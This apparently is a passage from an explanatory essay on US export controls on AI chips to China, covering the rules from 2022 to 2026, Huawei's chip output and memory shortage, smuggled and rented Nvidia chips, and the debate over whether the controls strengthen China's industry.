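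A GPS correction was a short radio message and end-to-end encryption needs only an app, so once a few engineers had worked out how to make them, everyone else could copy the solution. But someone with the complete drawings of an EUV machine would still have to make its mirrors, its laser and thousands of other parts, and then learn to keep it running.

Much of that skill comes from practice, and even using finished chips requires it. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Building chipmaking equipment takes even longer. Epoch AI expects no Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, which would keep SMIC at roughly its present level of technology for the rest of the decade.

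Better software can reduce the number of chips a task needs, and Chinese developers have been good at this. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, described some of their methods in testimony to Congress (Chan 2026). One is sparse attention. A model normally compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. Comparing each token with only 2,000 selected ones would take about 200 million, or 25 times fewer. But such methods are usually public, so companies with more chips can use them too.

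### US export controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the first rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips, or equipment for making them, to China. Chips needed a licence only if they were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with each other. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model. A year after the first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed.

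BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the main 2023 limit of 4,800.

The controls also cover goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment, which is how the United States can restrict exports from a factory in Taiwan. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* expanded the controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment. BIS began restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the same time.

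After that, policy changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That September BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and in November it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register (2025)).

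In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. BIS had normally refused such licences, but it began to consider each application individually under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the government would take 25% of the revenue, through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

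Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was studying this practice in August 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to it. A new rule, which BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, took effect on 19 November.

The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, which is

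12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

Data centres that work together count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between linked sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

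### How much computing power China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so in H100-equivalents Huawei's total is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's total in H100-equivalents would be 6% of Nvidia's.

Many of Huawei's chips also depend on foreign memory that it can't easily replace:

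| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 restrictions took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times that amount of HBM, which Epoch AI calls implausible, it would reach about 11%.

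The shortage of memory accounts for most of the gap today. If China's total includes only chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much computing power (73 × 2.7). In 2028, Nvidia would have only 11 times as much usable HBM, but it would get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte because China's chips would have fallen further behind in speed. The overall gap would be about 100 times.

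SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China's factories. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of pieces of Ascend silicon a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI, because the silicon is useless without memory. But it means Huawei's output could rise quickly if CXMT solved its production problems sooner than analysts expect.

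### The Horinger data centre

Satellite pictures provide a separate check on these estimates. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, and counted the cooling units on its roofs to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a total capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and what appeared to be water vapour helped show that three of them were running.

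The three buildings held an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, based on when the buildings started up and Huawei's sales at the time. That is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, but even the top of the range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

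At 30% of top speed, Horinger could do the computing for GPT-4 in

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (81,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 830,000 seconds,

or about 10 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take about 240 days, compared with 17 at Colossus 2. The controls have therefore not kept China from training models like those of 2023. They make it much slower to train the largest current models and to repeat an experiment that fails.

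### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have more computing power than Chinese factories can supply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.25 kilowatts each, that would be 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei's output for 2026.

Part of the evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese servers as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its first destination, so a server shipped through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Some of these are ordinary, unrestricted servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is typical of AI servers. This is strong evidence of smuggling, though the 1.5-gigawatt total also relies on private data.

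The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries in South-East Asia, and banks put loans for some data centres on hold. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Commerce also blacklisted seven companies in the region, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power. However, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

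Smuggling and renting help explain why estimates of the gap differ so much. Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, but Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts total American capacity at only about seven times China's.

### Chinese chips in everyday use

Chinese chips are already a practical substitute for foreign chips in running models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found that Chinese chips also run other popular models and are beginning to be used for training.

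Inference is easier to move to weaker chips because only a few have to work together on each answer, and because writing an answer depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. If the Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300, but the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

The evidence on training is weaker. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If each chip was as fast as an Ascend 910C, the cluster could in theory do the computing used to train GPT-4 in about 20 days. Keeping 50,000 chips supplied with data and working together is harder, and Huawei's software was weakest at this. Chinese companies also have political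 reasons to advertise their use of Chinese hardware.

### Do the controls strengthen China's chip industry?

Supporters say the controls preserve an American lead while it matters most. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies could use such chips to build training clusters as capable as American ones at 50% higher cost. Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, also wants tighter limits.

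Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to build its own industry, and that selling it American chips would keep it dependent. Nvidia has an obvious interest in those sales, but the mechanism is real. Epoch AI describes how developers forced onto Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in the software, which Huawei then fixes, making the chips more attractive to the next developer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that China doesn't need as many chips as the United States, only enough to train competitive models. However, that number keeps rising. The paper cited American training clusters of about 100,000 chips, and the largest site now has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

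Rhodium Group modelled how much more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, under two policies:

| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent American computing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave a wider gap in either column. But if the controls caused the faster growth, the right comparison is between slow growth without them and fast growth with them. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold with or without controls. The controls would still have widened it in the meantime, to twelvefold in 2027 instead of about six or sevenfold.

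It is hard to tell how much growth the controls cause. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule, so Chinese demand for AI chips would have soared anyway. Three kinds of data would help:

- HBM production at CXMT. Forecasts have it going from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and steady progress towards that would suggest that the restrictions on memory are buying only a few years.
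- Purchases by Chinese developers who can get both H200s and Ascends. If they mostly chose H200s, the controls would be supplying Huawei with customers. Beijing discourages companies from buying American chips, so the figures would have to separate preference from pressure.
- Huawei's unfilled orders. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that it had put off selling AI chips abroad. A company that already sells everything it can make doesn't produce more this year because it gains more customers, though it may invest more for later.

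On present evidence, the controls seem to limit China's supply of advanced chips until at least 2028, because Huawei's output is held back by a shortage of memory, not by a lack of customers. Allowing more sales of finished chips to China would add to its supply now without doing much to slow CXMT. The argument that controls backfire is more plausible for the 2030s, when Chinese factories may be able to use extra money and experience to make more chips.

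### What a limit on chips can't stop

A company needs chips to train a model and more chips to serve more customers. Fewer chips mean fewer experiments, smaller training runs and longer waits for users. But a company trains a model only once, and copying the weights takes no AI chips. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware, including hardware the developer couldn't legally buy.

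This is already happening on a large scale. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that America's lead in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that businesses across the American economy were using Chinese open-weight models because of their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. It found much of this use hard to track. The committee compared the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid to remove.

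The comparison understates the difficulty, since inspectors can find a telephone mast and take it down. The November rule may make Moonshot's next model slower and more expensive to train, but the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been public for 15 days when the rule took effect.
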